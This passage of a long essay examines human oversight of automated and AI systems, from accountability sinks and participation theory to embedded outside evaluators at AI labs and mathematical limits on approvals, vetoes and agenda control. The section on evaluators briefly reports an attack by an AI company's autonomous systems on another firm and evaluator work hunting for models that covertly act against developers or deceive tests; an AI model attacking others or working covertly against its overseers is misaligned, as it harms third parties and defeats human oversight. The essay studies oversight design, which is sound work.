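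Elish found that operators do not always take the blame. In the mid-1980s a radiation therapy machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses after technicians typed a certain series of commands very quickly. The screen showed that no dose had been delivered, so the technicians had no way of knowing about the overdoses. Blame went to the manufacturer, which she suggests was partly because months of inquiry had traced the fault to the software before the story became public.

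The comparison suggests that the people most at risk are those with just enough control to look responsible. Suppose a supervisor at the delivery firm must approve 480 route changes in an eight-hour shift, which leaves one minute for each and no time to phone a driver about ice. If a van slides off a hill, the supervisor's approval is on record, and the firm can discipline the supervisor and keep the software. Without the approval step, people would ask who had bought the software.

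In Detroit, for example, police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong, the first known arrest of this kind in the United States. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) reports that all three companies behind the system blamed the people who used it. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", and the force disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

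Blame can also make people more careful, which is the main reason to doubt that it only protects the center. An engineer who will answer for a bridge has a strong motive to check the drawings and can refuse to sign them. This does some good if the engineer has time to check and isn't overruled. The supervisor with 480 approvals has the same motive but not enough time to check them.

Sometimes nobody gets the blame. In *The Unaccountability Machine* (2024), the economist Dan Davies calls an arrangement that produces this result an "accountability sink". An organization hands a decision to a rule book or procedure, so that the people who meet the public cannot change it and the public cannot reach anybody who can. An airline passenger bumped from an overbooked flight can complain to the employee at the gate, who did not set the policy and cannot make an exception. One of his examples is the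 death of 440 ground squirrels at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport in 1999. They had arrived without the right papers, and airline staff followed a procedure and put them through an industrial shredder. It was hard to find any one person who had chosen that outcome.

Davies builds on Stafford Beer's cybernetics. A head office cannot handle everything, so rules and staff have to filter the complaints that reach it. A filter becomes a sink when it also stops the feedback that should have changed the decision. Davies adopts Beer's maxim that the purpose of a system is what it does, so an outsider can study the effect without proving that anybody intended it.

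The same employee can serve as a sink, absorbing everyday complaints at the service desk, and as a crumple zone, taking the blame after a disaster. The sink shields the firm's managers, who are at the center, from drivers' anger about a bad route. But it also keeps them from learning that the route is bad, which matters to them if they bear any of the consequences of mistakes.

### Rules that license the system

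Some governments use algorithms to help decide who gets bail, welfare or a visit from child protection. Many laws allow this only if a person oversees the decision. Green argues that people cannot provide the oversight these laws expect, and that requiring it makes flawed algorithms look safe, so governments adopt systems they would otherwise have had to fix or abandon.

He surveyed 41 documents from around the world: 23 laws and bills, 8 pieces of official guidance, and 10 documents about disputed American tools that predict crime or child neglect. They take three approaches:

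- **Restricting decisions made "solely" by machine.** Twenty laws and bills do this, most prominently the European Union's data protection law. Twelve of them give people the right to ask for a human to step in afterward.
- **Insisting on human discretion.** Fourteen documents stress that a person makes the final decision or can override the algorithm, including all ten about the American tools.
- **Requiring "meaningful" human input.** Seven documents, including the 2018 European guidance, try to rule out rubber-stamping. Besides the authority to disagree, they suggest that the overseer needs to understand the algorithm and weigh other information, but none defines "meaningful" precisely.

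These numbers are better evidence of the range of policies than of how common each one is, because Green gathered the documents through searches and deliberately included two controversial kinds of tool. His argument covers only real-time oversight of individual results, so it applies to the delivery firm's supervisors but not to its panel.

The first step rests on experiments and field studies in which people followed bad advice or overrode good advice. The second rests on what courts and agencies say when they defend an algorithm. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS at sentencing. COMPAS is a commercial score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. The court knew of doubts about the score's accuracy and fairness, so it required a written list of them to accompany the score and relied on judges to use their discretion.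 It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score.

In Dahl's terms, the court allowed the score to be used because the score had no power over the sentence. Green points out that this is contradictory, because there is no reason to use a score that may only accompany sentences judges would have passed anyway. To improve sentences, the score has to change some of them, and then the court's worries apply again.

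Austria's public employment service similarly defended an algorithm that helps decide what support job seekers get. The agency praised the algorithm as objective and precise, but when critics pointed out its limits, described it as only a second opinion for staff to review. Arguing this way lets an agency credit the algorithm for good results and blame staff for bad ones.

People's trust in a procedure does not show that it is a sham, as the delivery firm's approval step illustrated. Green avoids this difficulty by arguing separately that oversight fails before objecting to the reassurance it gives people.

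But the first step combines two kinds of failure, deferring too much to a system and overriding it badly. London police officers believed far more of a facial recognition system's matches than they should have, so they added little to its output. But American judges regularly depart from risk scores. They often jail people whom the tool would have released, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green counts this as a failure of oversight because it makes the decisions worse. Yet these judges do constrain the system, since a defendant jailed against the tool's advice would have gone home if the judge had followed it. Their record is a reason to doubt that human discretion protects people, but it does not show that the judges are there only for appearance.

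The second step also depends on what governments would do without the rules. Green would not let them run the algorithms alone. He wants agencies to justify each algorithm publicly before they use it. In Wisconsin, having a human judge clearly helped make the score acceptable in court, because the court made judicial discretion a condition of using it. The Austrian case is less clear. If the agency could not have called its algorithm a second opinion, it might have dropped the algorithm, or used it anyway and told job seekers that the computer had decided.

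## The case that participation needs power from outside the system

The respected driver whom management seats on its planning committee could help or hinder management. Suppose the driver knows about the fifty new vans only from the firm's slides, and management can give the seat to someone else at any time. Suppose instead that a union elected the driver, a union engineer has read the supplier's contract, the law protects the driver's job, and the other drivers have a strike fund. The committee and its rules are the same in both cases, but on the third view the driver is likely to constrain the firm only in the second case.

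The view holds that a seat constrains a system if its holder has an independent base, meaning information, protection and resources that the system does not supply. A shortage of one is hard to offset with the others. Suppose a committee member has a 50% chance of noticing that a plan will hurt the drivers, a 50% chance of daring to say so after noticing, and a 50% chance of getting the plan changed after speaking up. The chance of all three is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or one in eight. Perfect information would make noticing certain but raise the overall chance only to one in four. If the firm can safely ignore every objection, the chance is zero however well informed the member is.

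The view overlaps with the indispensability argument, because drivers who can stop work already have power that does not come from the firm. But a driver who refuses alone may just lose the job, and to refuse together, drivers need some way to organize and to pay their rent while they are not working. Denver's residents changed a plan without any of this, but they depended on the planners' goodwill.

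### Pateman's three kinds of participation

The political theorist Carole Pateman set out a stricter standard in *Participation and Democratic Theory* (1970). She wanted workplaces to become more democratic, partly because she thought people learn to govern themselves by doing it, and she found that writers on management used "participation" for almost any friendly contact between bosses and workers. She distinguished three kinds:

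- **Pseudo-participation.** Managers have already made a decision and use discussion to get employees to accept it. Pateman took the term from the political scientist Sidney Verba.
- **Partial participation.** Workers can influence a decision, but management keeps the final say.
- **Full participation.** Every member of the group that decides has equal power over the outcome.

Participation in the delivery firm's panel could be pseudo, partial or full. It is pseudo if the panel votes on priorities after management has signed a contract that fixes them. It is partial if management listens to the vote and sometimes changes its mind. It is full if the nine members have equal votes, nobody outside the panel can overrule them, and the result binds the firm.

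Pateman ties full participation to equal power because workers who can only influence a decision remain permanent subordinates. However often they persuade their managers, the managers still decide when to agree. With equal power, workers and managers form one group that regulates its own work, rather than one side granting the other's requests.

She also separates everyday decisions about work from decisions about the whole enterprise. British coal miners in self-organizing teams divided the tasks among themselves, so they had full participation at the lower level, but management still ran the mine. Similarly, a driver could have an equal vote on the week's shifts but no vote on whether the firm buys self-driving vans.

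On the third view, equality inside the panel is not enough, because the firm that created the panel can abolish it. A union strong enough to block a decision fits poorly into Pateman's scheme, because management loses the final say it has in partial participation, but individual workers do not gain equal power over the outcome.

### A union with its own experts

The Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union tried to build an independent base in the early 1970s, when factories were bringing in computers to plan production. It worked with Kristen Nygaard, a computer scientist at the Norwegian Computing Center in Oslo and co-inventor of the programming language Simula. Nygaard had worked for years on mathematical planning methods for industry and had come to think managers were using them to tighten their control over workers. A state research council funded the project.

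The researchers first planned to survey what workers wanted from the new systems and write a report. They and the union dropped this plan because a report would do little for a shop steward (a workplace representative elected by union members) whose employer was about to install a computer. They decided to count as results only the actions that the union or its local branches took because of the project. Groups of workers at several plants studied the planning and control systems in their own firms, and the researchers wrote textbooks for them on planning and data processing.

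If the union had asked management to explain the systems, it might have strengthened management's control. The Norwegian sociologist Stein Bråten explained why in 1973, in his theory of "model monopoly". When only one side has a developed way of describing a situation, the other side has to borrow it to take part in the discussion, and more communication can then increase the stronger side's control. Suppose the delivery firm's software measures minutes per parcel but not tiredness. If management shares all its data, the drivers become better at arguing about minutes, but they still need someone of their own to ask what the software leaves out.

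Data agreements followed, first at individual workplaces and then, in 1975, between the national federations of unions and employers. Management had to tell shop stewards about planned computer systems in good time and in language that nonspecialists could follow. Stewards could see documentation and take part in developing the systems, and workers could choose a "data shop steward" to specialize in them. The Working Environment Act of 1977 gave employees legal rights to information, training and a part in designing such systems. Norwegian employees already elected representatives to company boards.

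In Pateman's terms, all this was partial participation. The agreements gave stewards the right to be informed and to argue, but employers kept the right to decide. A steward who objected to a system still had to bargain, and the outcome depended on the union's strength at that plant. A small workplace with few union members might have nobody with time to read the documents. After a few years of meetings with the firm's programmers, a data steward may also share more of their assumptions than those of the welders the steward represents.

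### Approval before use

Norwegian stewards could object to a system, but the employer did not have to satisfy them before installing it. For government algorithms, Green proposes to put the burden on the agency that wants the system. His alternative to relying on a person who checks each result is "institutional oversight", which has two stages:

1. The agency justifies the algorithm in writing. It has to show that the algorithm respects fundamental rights, suits the kind of decision, can be trusted, and improves the decisions people make. If the agency plans to have staff oversee it, it also needs evidence that this oversight works.
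2. The agency publishes the justification, and the public reviews it through a democratic process. The agency may not use the algorithm until it has approval.

An agency could not use an algorithm that fails the first stage, even if it promised that a human would check everything. Before using facial recognition, for example, Detroit's police would have had to show that detectives given a wrong match usually reject it. They could have tested this by giving detectives a mixture of right and wrong matches. Green's proposal would stop agencies from assuming that human reviewers help, without banning algorithms or removing the reviewers.

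Reviewing a system before anyone uses it also matters because some effects outlast the system. In *Beyond Individual Accountability*, Bogiatzis-Gibbons gives the example of Kentucky, which withdrew an error-prone system for detecting welfare fraud. Social work there had already become more automated and less skilled, and it stayed that way.

Public review could turn into one of Arnstein's hearings, where officials explain and residents merely assent. Bogiatzis-Gibbons argues that, to prevent this, an authority independent of the executive should supervise government AI, modelled on the separate "control" branch of government that the Chinese revolutionary Sun Yat-sen proposed. Disclosure also achieves little unless civil society groups have the capacity to analyse it, which is much what the Norwegian union had concluded about documents from management. Citizens' assemblies need to hear competing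 experts, or the experts can capture them.

### Outside evaluators in AI companies

AI companies have recently begun letting outsiders examine their work from within. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had already made a similar commitment. These evaluators provide systemic oversight by assessing the models and the company's safety practices, rather than approving individual outputs.

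Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on October 15 that the company had started giving such access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI. Anthropic says it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so evaluators should see the evidence and report their conclusions. The Ukrainian journalist Dmytro Sizov (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams, and that Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

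A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four evaluators: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo looks for signs that models work covertly against their developers, and six of its staff will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behavior.

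| | METR at Anthropic, October terms | Evaluators at OpenAI, November terms |
|---|---|---|
| Who publishes | METR, and Anthropic has no veto | The evaluators, but Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the company can redact | Information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Confidential information, which for Transluce includes any non-public information |
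| Delay | None among the terms that Sizov lists | OpenAI can request one |
| What evaluators can say about redactions | Whether they think the redactions are justified | How the redactions affected their conclusions |

Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo's terms rule out redactions made simply because a finding is unfavorable. But Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo may say so. Transluce will also give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so some people with authority over the company will see material redacted from the public version.

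METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), its first large report from inside the company, shows how much redaction can matter. The report covers how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks there, from August to late October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, and conducted about fifteen interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

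For this report, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, whereas the October terms limited redactions to narrow categories. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it removed information that could help competitors move faster. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions unless otherwise noted.

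Readers of the November report therefore have to trust METR on much of it, but they know how much is missing because METR had the right to tell them. This gives the company a reason to redact less. Publication gives METR power over what outsiders believe, but to change what Anthropic trains or releases, METR has to persuade someone who can pressure the company, such as its customers or lawmakers. This may be starting to happen. The report raised concern about AI that builds more powerful AI, and some people in the field are calling for regulation of the practice, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

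### Borrowed access and captured watchdogs

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but a bank, unlike Anthropic, cannot ask its examiners to leave. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) answers with a flat no, partly because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. The piece appeared in September, before Anthropic published its terms. The ban on vetoes in those terms addresses some of the concern about publication, but METR still uses Anthropic's laptops and desks.

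OpenAI's evaluators depend on the company even more. It approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships. In December, Nightingale researchers said the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definite finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*.

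A company that cut off its evaluators would attract bad publicity, so their access has some value even without a law guaranteeing it. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI declined. But it also hopes to return in early 2027 for a more complete assessment with broader access, and any evaluator who wants to be invited back has a reason to avoid conflict with the company.

Outsiders can also grow too close to the people they watch. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research center with some of them. An accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR took no payment from Anthropic for the November report, and Transluce takes none from OpenAI, although the companies cover computing costs. *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic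 and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation.

An outside body can be independent of the company and still fail the people it is supposed to protect. The land-grant colleges in the Tennessee Valley had plenty of power of their own, and they used it to benefit better-off farmers. Union leaders may similarly care more about keeping their organization alive than about a single depot's complaint.

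A law could fix the problem of revocable access, but it would need supporters strong enough to defend it. In *Worker Participation, Dependency, and the Politics of Reform in Latin America*, Stephens compares schemes for worker participation in Jamaica, Chile and Peru. Unions and labor parties had been the main force behind such schemes in Western Europe. In these three countries, reforming governments introduced them because the unions were too weak to win them from employers, although Salvador Allende's government in Chile did have a strong union base. Stephens finds that the same design could have different effects depending on how unions and parties responded. In Peru, a military government that had seized power in 1968 introduced the scheme. Another coup replaced its president in 1975, and the new government rolled back part of the reforms.

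## How much an approval, a veto or a vote can change

A right that nobody can revoke may still give its holder little influence if it only lets them answer yes or no to proposals somebody else has chosen. Since the 1950s, researchers in cybernetics, information theory, economics and political science have proved mathematical limits on what people can change by approving, refusing or voting. Each limit rests on assumptions, and some of these assumptions fail when an AI does the coordinating, so people's influence can be smaller or larger than the formulas imply.

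### Responses and disturbances

Stafford Beer based his case for local autonomy on Ashby's law of requisite variety. Ashby (1956) derives the law in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* from a game between two players. One causes a disturbance by picking a row of a table. The other, the regulator, sees the row and picks a column. The letter where the row and column meet is the outcome.

| Disturbance | Response α | Response β | Response γ |
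|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

A regulator who wants *a* can always get it by answering 1 with β, 2 with α and 3 with γ. Without γ, at least two different letters will occur, whatever the regulator does. With only α, all three occur. Ashby proved that, in general, the number of different outcomes is at least the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

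Suppose nine kinds of problems can disrupt a delivery route, from ice to a locked gate, and each would lead to a different result. A supervisor who can only approve or reject the AI's plan has two responses. Nine divided by two is 4.5, so at least five different results will still occur, however good the supervisor's judgment is.

The proof assumes that no letter appears twice in a column, so if a regulator always responds in the same way, each disturbance produces a different outcome. Many real situations are easier to regulate. In one of Ashby's examples, a tortoise's shell reduces the effects of bites and blows to almost nothing, so the tortoise doesn't have to tell them apart. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* gives the example of a bacterium that finds food and avoids poisons with only two actions, speeding up or slowing down its random movements. Ashby's fuller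 formula therefore subtracts whatever variety the surroundings absorb.

A stop button can work for the same reason. Parking a van is harmless whether it has bad brakes or an overloaded axle, so the supervisor doesn't need a separate response for each fault. But if the van is carrying urgent medicine, parking it may do harm too, and the supervisor needs more than a stop button.

Ashby also applied his law of requisite variety to rulers. He reckoned that Hitler, as a regulator of events in Germany, was "just 1 man-power, and no more". An AI coordinator that recomputes every driver's route in seconds is largely free of this limit on how much one person can regulate, but the people who check the coordinator are still bound by it.

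### What fifty approvals carry

Information theory measures variety in bits. The answer to a yes-or-no question carries one bit if both answers are equally likely. Picking one of 16 equally likely options takes four such answers, or 4 bits. Suppose the delivery AI sends 1,000 instructions a day and chooses each from 16 equally likely options. Together, the instructions carry 4,000 bits. If supervisors approve or reject 50 of them, their decisions carry at most 50 bits, or 1.25 percent as much.

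Fifty answers carry 50 bits only if supervisors refuse about half of the proposals they see. If they approve 98 of every 100, their answers are easy to predict and carry about 0.14 bits each, or about 7 bits in total.

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, proved how information limits control. They measure uncertainty about a system's state in bits and ask how much of it a controller can remove. Let Δ*H*(open) be the most that a controller can remove without looking at the system, and let *I* be the information a controller gets by looking. Then the most that a controller who looks can remove is:

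Δ*H*(closed) ≤ Δ*H*(open) + *I*

Each bit of observation therefore lets a controller remove at most one more bit of uncertainty than it could without looking. In the paper's simplest example, a light is equally likely to be on or off, and the controller can only leave it alone or flip it. A controller who doesn't look can't reduce the uncertainty, because the light is still equally likely to be on or off after a flip. A controller who looks gets 1 bit and can turn the light off every time. If the controller sees correctly only nine times in ten, looking provides about 0.53 bits, and the light ends up on one time in ten. A supervisor who approves routes without reading them is like the controller who doesn't look.

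Fixed rules can remove much uncertainty without anyone reviewing individual instructions. Suppose the firm bans every route over the hill in January, which rules out 8 of the 16 options for each instruction. Each instruction then carries 3 bits instead of 4. Over 1,000 instructions a day, the ban removes 1,000 bits, twenty times as many as 50 reviews can carry.

Removing uncertainty is necessary for control, as Touchette and Lloyd note, but it isn't sufficient, since a van that takes the wrong route every morning is also predictable. The count also gives every instruction equal weight, although the 50 that supervisors see may be the dangerous ones. The theorem covers only controllers without memory, and the longer paper that followed, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, leaves memory, learning and systems of many interacting parts to future work. This is a serious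 gap for AI, because if the delivery AI learns from refusals, a single refusal may change thousands of later instructions.

### Why a goal can matter more than an approval

Ashby's table also shows how somebody can control a system while knowing almost nothing about it. The regulator can get *b* or *c* as reliably as *a*. Ashby adds a third person, who tells the regulator which letter to get and must be obeyed. This person decides every outcome without ever having to see a disturbance, and has more complete control when the regulator is better. A dictator with capable and obedient officials is in the same position, so the figure of one man-power understates what a dictator can bring about.

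Suppose the firm's panel votes on whether the AI should aim to deliver every parcel on the promised day or to end every shift on time, and the choice would change the AI's instructions in 600 of the 1,000 cases. The vote carries 1 bit and changes 600 instructions, while the supervisors' answers carry up to 50 bits and directly change at most 50.

This does not contradict the theorem, because bits measure how many alternatives people choose among, not how much those alternatives differ. With 50 yes-or-no answers, supervisors can choose among 2⁵⁰ daily plans, but all of these share the other 950 instructions. The panel chooses between only two plans, but they differ in most of what the drivers do. The jury in Buterin's proposal has the same kind of leverage as the panel.

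The panel has this much influence only if the AI can achieve either goal and pursues the one the panel chooses. Voting on goals also won't reveal the one route that crosses a flooded road, so the panel can't replace the supervisors. And the panel chose between two goals that somebody else had picked.

### The fallback outcome

Agenda control is the power to choose which proposals people vote on, and in what order. In *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, Romer and Rosenthal (1978) studied a simple form in which one proposer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the voters refuse, they get a fallback set in advance by law, such as last year's budget or no budget at all.

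Suppose the delivery firm's panel has to approve the percentage of routes that self-driving vans will take over. For simplicity, this example treats the panel as one voter. Its first choice is 50 percent, and it likes other figures less the further they are from 50. Management wants 100 percent and knows the panel's preferences.

| Fallback if the panel refuses | Highest figure the panel accepts | Reduction from management's 100 |
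|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 80 | 20 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 |

If the fallback is 20, the panel accepts 80, because both are 30 away from the 50 it wants and a tie counts as a yes in the model. If the fallback is 0, it accepts 100 for the same reason, and its veto achieves nothing. If the fallback is 50, it can keep that. Management only makes offers the panel will accept, so the panel's voting record shows no refusals in any of the three cases.

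In the model, giving people more to approve can leave them worse off, a result Romer and Rosenthal call seemingly perverse. For example, school officials might want to spend 100 in a district where the typical voter wants 50. If the law lets the officials spend 40 without a vote, the fallback is 40, and voters will approve at most 60. If all spending requires a vote, the fallback is 0, and the officials can get 100, because voters would rather pay too much than close the schools.

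Oregon had rules of this kind. A school district could raise a certain amount without a vote, based on its 1916 spending plus 6 percent a year, and in many districts that amount was zero. Romer and Rosenthal predicted that, other things being equal, districts with a low allowance would spend more, but they were still working on a test when they published. They also describe a highway department that must demolish an old bridge to replace it. The worse the old bridge is, the more expensive a replacement the department can get approved. If it is bad enough, voters approve a larger budget than any of them would have chosen.

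The result depends on having one proposer, one vote, and voters who don't form coalitions. If proposers competed freely, the offer would move toward what the typical voter wants, whatever the fallback. Romer and Rosenthal left open how much power a proposer would keep under weaker competition. Voters who expect a second offer may also do better by refusing the first. Romer and Rosenthal's sequel, *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979), examines uncertain turnout and a series of votes.

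The assumption most likely to fail inside a firm is that the law fixes the fallback. Suppose supervisors who reject the AI's plan can go back to routes that dispatchers draw up by hand. Once the firm has let the dispatchers go, rejecting the plan means no parcels leave the depot. The supervisors still have the same right to refuse, but they will now accept much worse plans. A union's strike fund has the opposite effect, because it makes a refusal easier for the drivers to live with. On this point the model supports the view that participants need resources of their own.

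### The order of the votes

With several issues at stake, the person who sets the agenda may not need a bad fallback. *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) showed that if voters always choose whichever of two proposals they like better, without looking ahead, a series of majority votes can lead them from almost any outcome to almost any other. The exception is when there is an outcome that no proposal can beat, which is rare with two or more issues.

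Suppose three delegates, from depots A, B and C, are dividing twelve new vans. Each depot starts with four, and each delegate cares only about how many their own depot gets. Head office wants the vans for a central pool and decides what the delegates vote on.

| Proposal | A | B | C | Central pool | Who votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | |
| First vote | 5 | 5 | 0 | 2 | A and B |
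| Second vote | 6 | 0 | 1 | 5 | A and C |
| Third vote | 0 | 1 | 2 | 9 | B and C |

Each proposal beats the one before it by two votes to one. After three votes, head office has nine of the twelve vans and every depot has fewer than it started with. All three delegates would now vote to go back to the starting point, which would complete a cycle, but head office doesn't offer them that vote.

*General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (McKelvey, 1979) extended the theorem to a wide range of preferences. The extension mainly requires that small changes in a proposal don't cause sudden jumps in how much people like it, and that no two voters have the same preferences even over a small range of proposals. An agenda can then reach even outcomes that everyone likes less than some alternative, as McKelvey pointed out and as the depots found. Researchers who had taken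 part in an important committee decision reported in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) that, in some circumstances, controlling the agenda appeared to be enough to control what a group decides, though they did not yet know how wide the range of those circumstances was.

Ordinary rules of procedure can take away much of this power. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, set out several conditions under which it fails or weakens, and the van example shows how two of them work:

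- **The status quo comes last.** British and American parliamentary procedure normally puts the existing arrangement into the final vote. The winning proposal must then beat four vans each, so two depots need at least five, and head office can get no more than two.
- **The delegates see the whole agenda and look ahead.** In the second vote, A's delegate would turn down a sixth van, because taking it leads to none at all in the third. The result is five, five and none, and head office again gets two.

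The agenda setter also has to know what the voters want, and the voters have to be willing to vote for very small improvements. Another remedy is to vote on one issue at a time, which Shepsle (1979) examined in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* in response to McKelvey.

Even without such rules, it takes many votes to move a group far from its center. Feld and colleagues picture two issues as the two directions on a map. Each voter has a favorite point and prefers proposals closer to it. A median line is any line with no more than half of the favorite points on either side, and the smallest circle that touches all the median lines is the "yolk". If the yolk has radius *r* and the status quo lies at distance *d* from its center, then after *k* votes the outcome can be no further from the center than:

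*d* + 2*kr*

With *r* = 1 and *d* = 2, three votes can take the group at most 8 units from the center. With *r* = 0.1, they can take it at most 2.6 units. A limit on how much each proposal may change slows the agenda setter further. With *r* = 1 and steps of no more than 6 units, one vote can move a group already 30 units out only 0.2 units further. Moving toward the center takes two votes at most. Feld and colleagues expect the yolk to be small compared with the spread of opinion when there are many voters, so a large panel should be harder to move far from the center than three depot delegates. This result does not cover the delegates, because they have no favorite point and always want more vans.

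AI could weaken some of these protections and strengthen others. A coordinator that has read years of the panel's messages may know its members' preferences well, and it can search millions of possible agendas. Personal AI agents voting on members' behalf may vote for improvements too small for a person to bother with. But these agents could also look many votes ahead, which would protect the members if the coordinator has to announce the agenda in advance.

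### Reviewers who make the same mistakes

A firm might try to make up for weak oversight by adding reviewers. Whether this helps depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Suppose *n* reviewers each estimate how long a route will take, and the firm uses the average. All of them are equally accurate, their errors have variance σ², and the errors of any two have correlation *r*, which is 0 if their mistakes are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the average's error is then:

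σ² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

For *m* fully independent reviewers, it would be σ² / *m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent reviewers:

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

If the errors of *n* reviewers have a correlation of *r*, the group is worth *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) independent reviewers. With 100 reviewers and a correlation of 0.5, this is 100 / 50.5, or about 2. Hiring another 900 barely changes it, because the effective number can never exceed 1/*r*. Ten reviewers with a correlation of 0.1 are worth more than 5 independent ones. The formula comes from Clemen and Winkler's *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985), which found that the limits on what such a group can contribute tend to be "remarkably low".

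Experts often agree closely because they have similar training and look at the same data. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu report an average correlation of 0.60 between forecasts by thirteen managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine of how many advertising pages it would sell. In other studies, correlations were between 0.76 and 0.79 for medical judgments and between 0.82 and 0.96 for economic models. Some of this agreement may come from experts being correct, so their errors may be less correlated than their judgments. Even so, a firm adding one more reviewer may do better with someone who makes different mistakes than with the most accurate candidate, a result Broomell and Budescu trace to the psychologist Robin Hogarth.

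Using several AI models as reviewers runs into the same problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine leading models from seven families about 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked how the second related to the first, for example whether it contradicted it. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, though the expected number would have been less than one if their errors had been independent.

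The count of 51 matters most where a single objection is enough to stop a plan. The formula for the effective number describes averages, so it doesn't apply to a veto. If any of nine reviewers can stop a route, a bad route gets through only when all nine miss the problem. One reviewer with an unusual source of information could catch it. But if all nine read the same AI summary of the route, an error in the summary could mislead them all.

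### Questions that can change the result

People may also differ in what a system asks them, and when. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, classify human involvement with an idea from the theory of computation, the oracle machine. This is a program that can pause, put a question to an outside source and continue with the answer. Here the outside source is a person. A question counts as a "real query" only if the program can continue in different ways after the answer and at least two different results are still possible. Stopping the program doesn't count as a result. This gives three types of involvement:

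| Type | Real queries | Example with a route planner |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | None | The planner shows one route, and the driver takes it or ignores it |
| Endpoint action | Exactly one, and the answer is the result | The planner shows several routes, such as the fastest and the most fuel-efficient, and the driver picks one |
| Involved interaction | More than one, with no limit fixed in advance | The driver wants to visit a sibling, and the planner asks when, why and with whom, and may end up suggesting a train |

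Chiodo and colleagues favor the involved type where possible, because it gives people more chances to bring in their own values and notice mistakes early. But after a long exchange, it may be impossible to work out which answer caused a failure, and therefore who is responsible.

Asking more questions doesn't always move a system into the involved type. A program that asks 20 yes-or-no questions from a fixed list could, in theory, offer every combination of answers as a single choice at the end. The two designs are mathematically nearly the same, but the single choice would have 2²⁰ options, just over a million, which is too many for a driver to read.

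Under these definitions, the delivery firm's supervisors are trivial monitors if all they can do is reject a route. By Dahl's test, they may have considerable power, because a van they stop doesn't go over the icy hill. The two tests give different results because Chiodo and colleagues ask what the program can produce, while Dahl asks what happens in the world. Chiodo and colleagues accept that a person who can only stop a system may play a crucial part in safety. The effect of stopping it depends on the fallback, which their classification leaves out.

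The panel fits none of the three types. It answers one question about goals, and the AI then computes routes for three months. Chiodo and colleagues mention such single-exchange arrangements but leave them for later work. Ashby's argument implies that one answer about goals can change more than a long conversation about details, so the number of real queries alone is a poor measure of influence.

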